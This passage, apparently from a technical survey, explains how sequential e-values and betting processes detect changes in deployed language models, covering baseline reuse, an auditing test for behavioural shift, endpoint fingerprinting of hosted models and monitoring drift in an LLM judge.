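Averages of e-values and products of independent e-values are also e-values, but averaging or multiplying p-values does not generally give a valid p-value (*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, 2026). Multiplying e-values from week to week requires a slightly weaker condition than independence, which is that each new e-value must average at most 1 given everything seen so far. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) defines sequential e-values this way.

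A reused baseline violates that condition. If five weekly batches have all scored below the baseline, the baseline probably scored high by chance, and the sixth e-value will average more than 1 even if the model never changed. A safe alternative is to add up the weekly e-values, divide by 52, and raise an alarm if the result reaches 20, which requires a sum of 1,040. If the model hasn't changed, the expected result after a year is at most 1, however the weeks depend on one another. But even if the model declined in January and every week gave an e-value of 10.5, the sum would reach only 546 by the end of December, so fresh baselines are worth collecting.

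Even with fresh baselines, a long quiet period makes a later change harder to detect. In a typical week without change, the signed-rank bet with λ = 0.2 shrinks the stake to about a sixth, so almost nothing is left after ten quiet weeks. The team can instead keep most of the stake in reserve, start betting another 1/52 of the original stake each week, and multiply each part by the weekly factor from then on. Three consecutive weeks like the running example, each with a factor of 10.5, would then raise an alarm whenever they came, since 10.5³/52 is about 22, which is above the alarm threshold.

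Clusters need the same care here as in a single test. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read price charts, makes each bet on a whole episode because the pairs within an episode are not independent.

### Two audits of changing models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a comparison of two available versions. Both versions answer each new prompt, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The stake then grows or shrinks by the factor

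(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.

If the two score distributions are the same, the two φ terms cancel on average. The tolerance ε permits a small change. If the largest average gap the network can find is at most ε, the factor averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The auditors declare a change when the stake reaches 20.

Richter and colleagues used further training to remove the safety training from three models, saving ten altered copies of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the copies closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. As a control, they compared batches from the same model run with different random seeds, 24 times per model and with up to 4,000 prompts each time. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, or at most one alarm in 24 comparisons. That is too few comparisons to rule out a true rate of 10%, so the guarantee depends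 mainly on the mathematics.

They also show how to set the tolerance in practice, by measuring how far the unchanged model moves under a variation the auditor considers harmless. For toxicity, the variation was a change in sampling settings. For translation, it was the difference between a plain prompt and one with worked examples, and with that tolerance the test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every trial after 100 prompts.

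*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring hosted models when no old version is available. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests and records the first token of each response. It measures how far the tokens for each prompt have moved from those in a baseline batch, sums these distances across prompts, and gets a p-value by shuffling responses between the two batches. It combines the p-values from successive checks using e-values. After an alarm, the latest batch becomes the new baseline.

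In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the serving software, the number of bits per weight and the temperature. The system raised an alarm at the next check in every case except a change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks. There were no false alarms. The paper does not specify how the system combines the e-values. Every check reuses the same baseline until an alarm, so multiplying the e-values would not give the usual guarantee against false alarms.

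On live services, the system flagged a change in one company's version of the Kimi K2 model at nearly every check in November 2025, but found none in the version hosted by the model's developer. The first company may have been sending requests to several differently configured machines, which would have made its endpoint too unstable for a test of exact equality. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a hardware switch.

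When a judge scores a continuous stream of answers, a change in the judge can also trigger an alarm. Li sets aside 200 human-graded answers and has the current judge rescore one of them after every five new answers. These answers and their grades are fixed, so only the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human grades. One betting process monitors that gap and another monitors the product. If both raise an alarm, Li attributes the alarms to the judge unless the product's alarm came first by more than a set margin.

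In simulations with 60 streams per data set, Li's test for judge changes raised a false alarm on about 3% of unchanged streams. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model, the test detected the change in all 60 streams from one data set and 50 of 60 from the other. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder case because it made the product look worse. With a margin of 300 answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams from one data set and all 120 from the other. The number of human-graded answers matters a great deal. In a trial with a large artificial shift in the judge's scores, only 50 human-graded answers and one rescoring per 20 new answers, the method wrongly attributed the judge's change to the product in 48 of 60 streams from one data set and 58 of 60 from the other.
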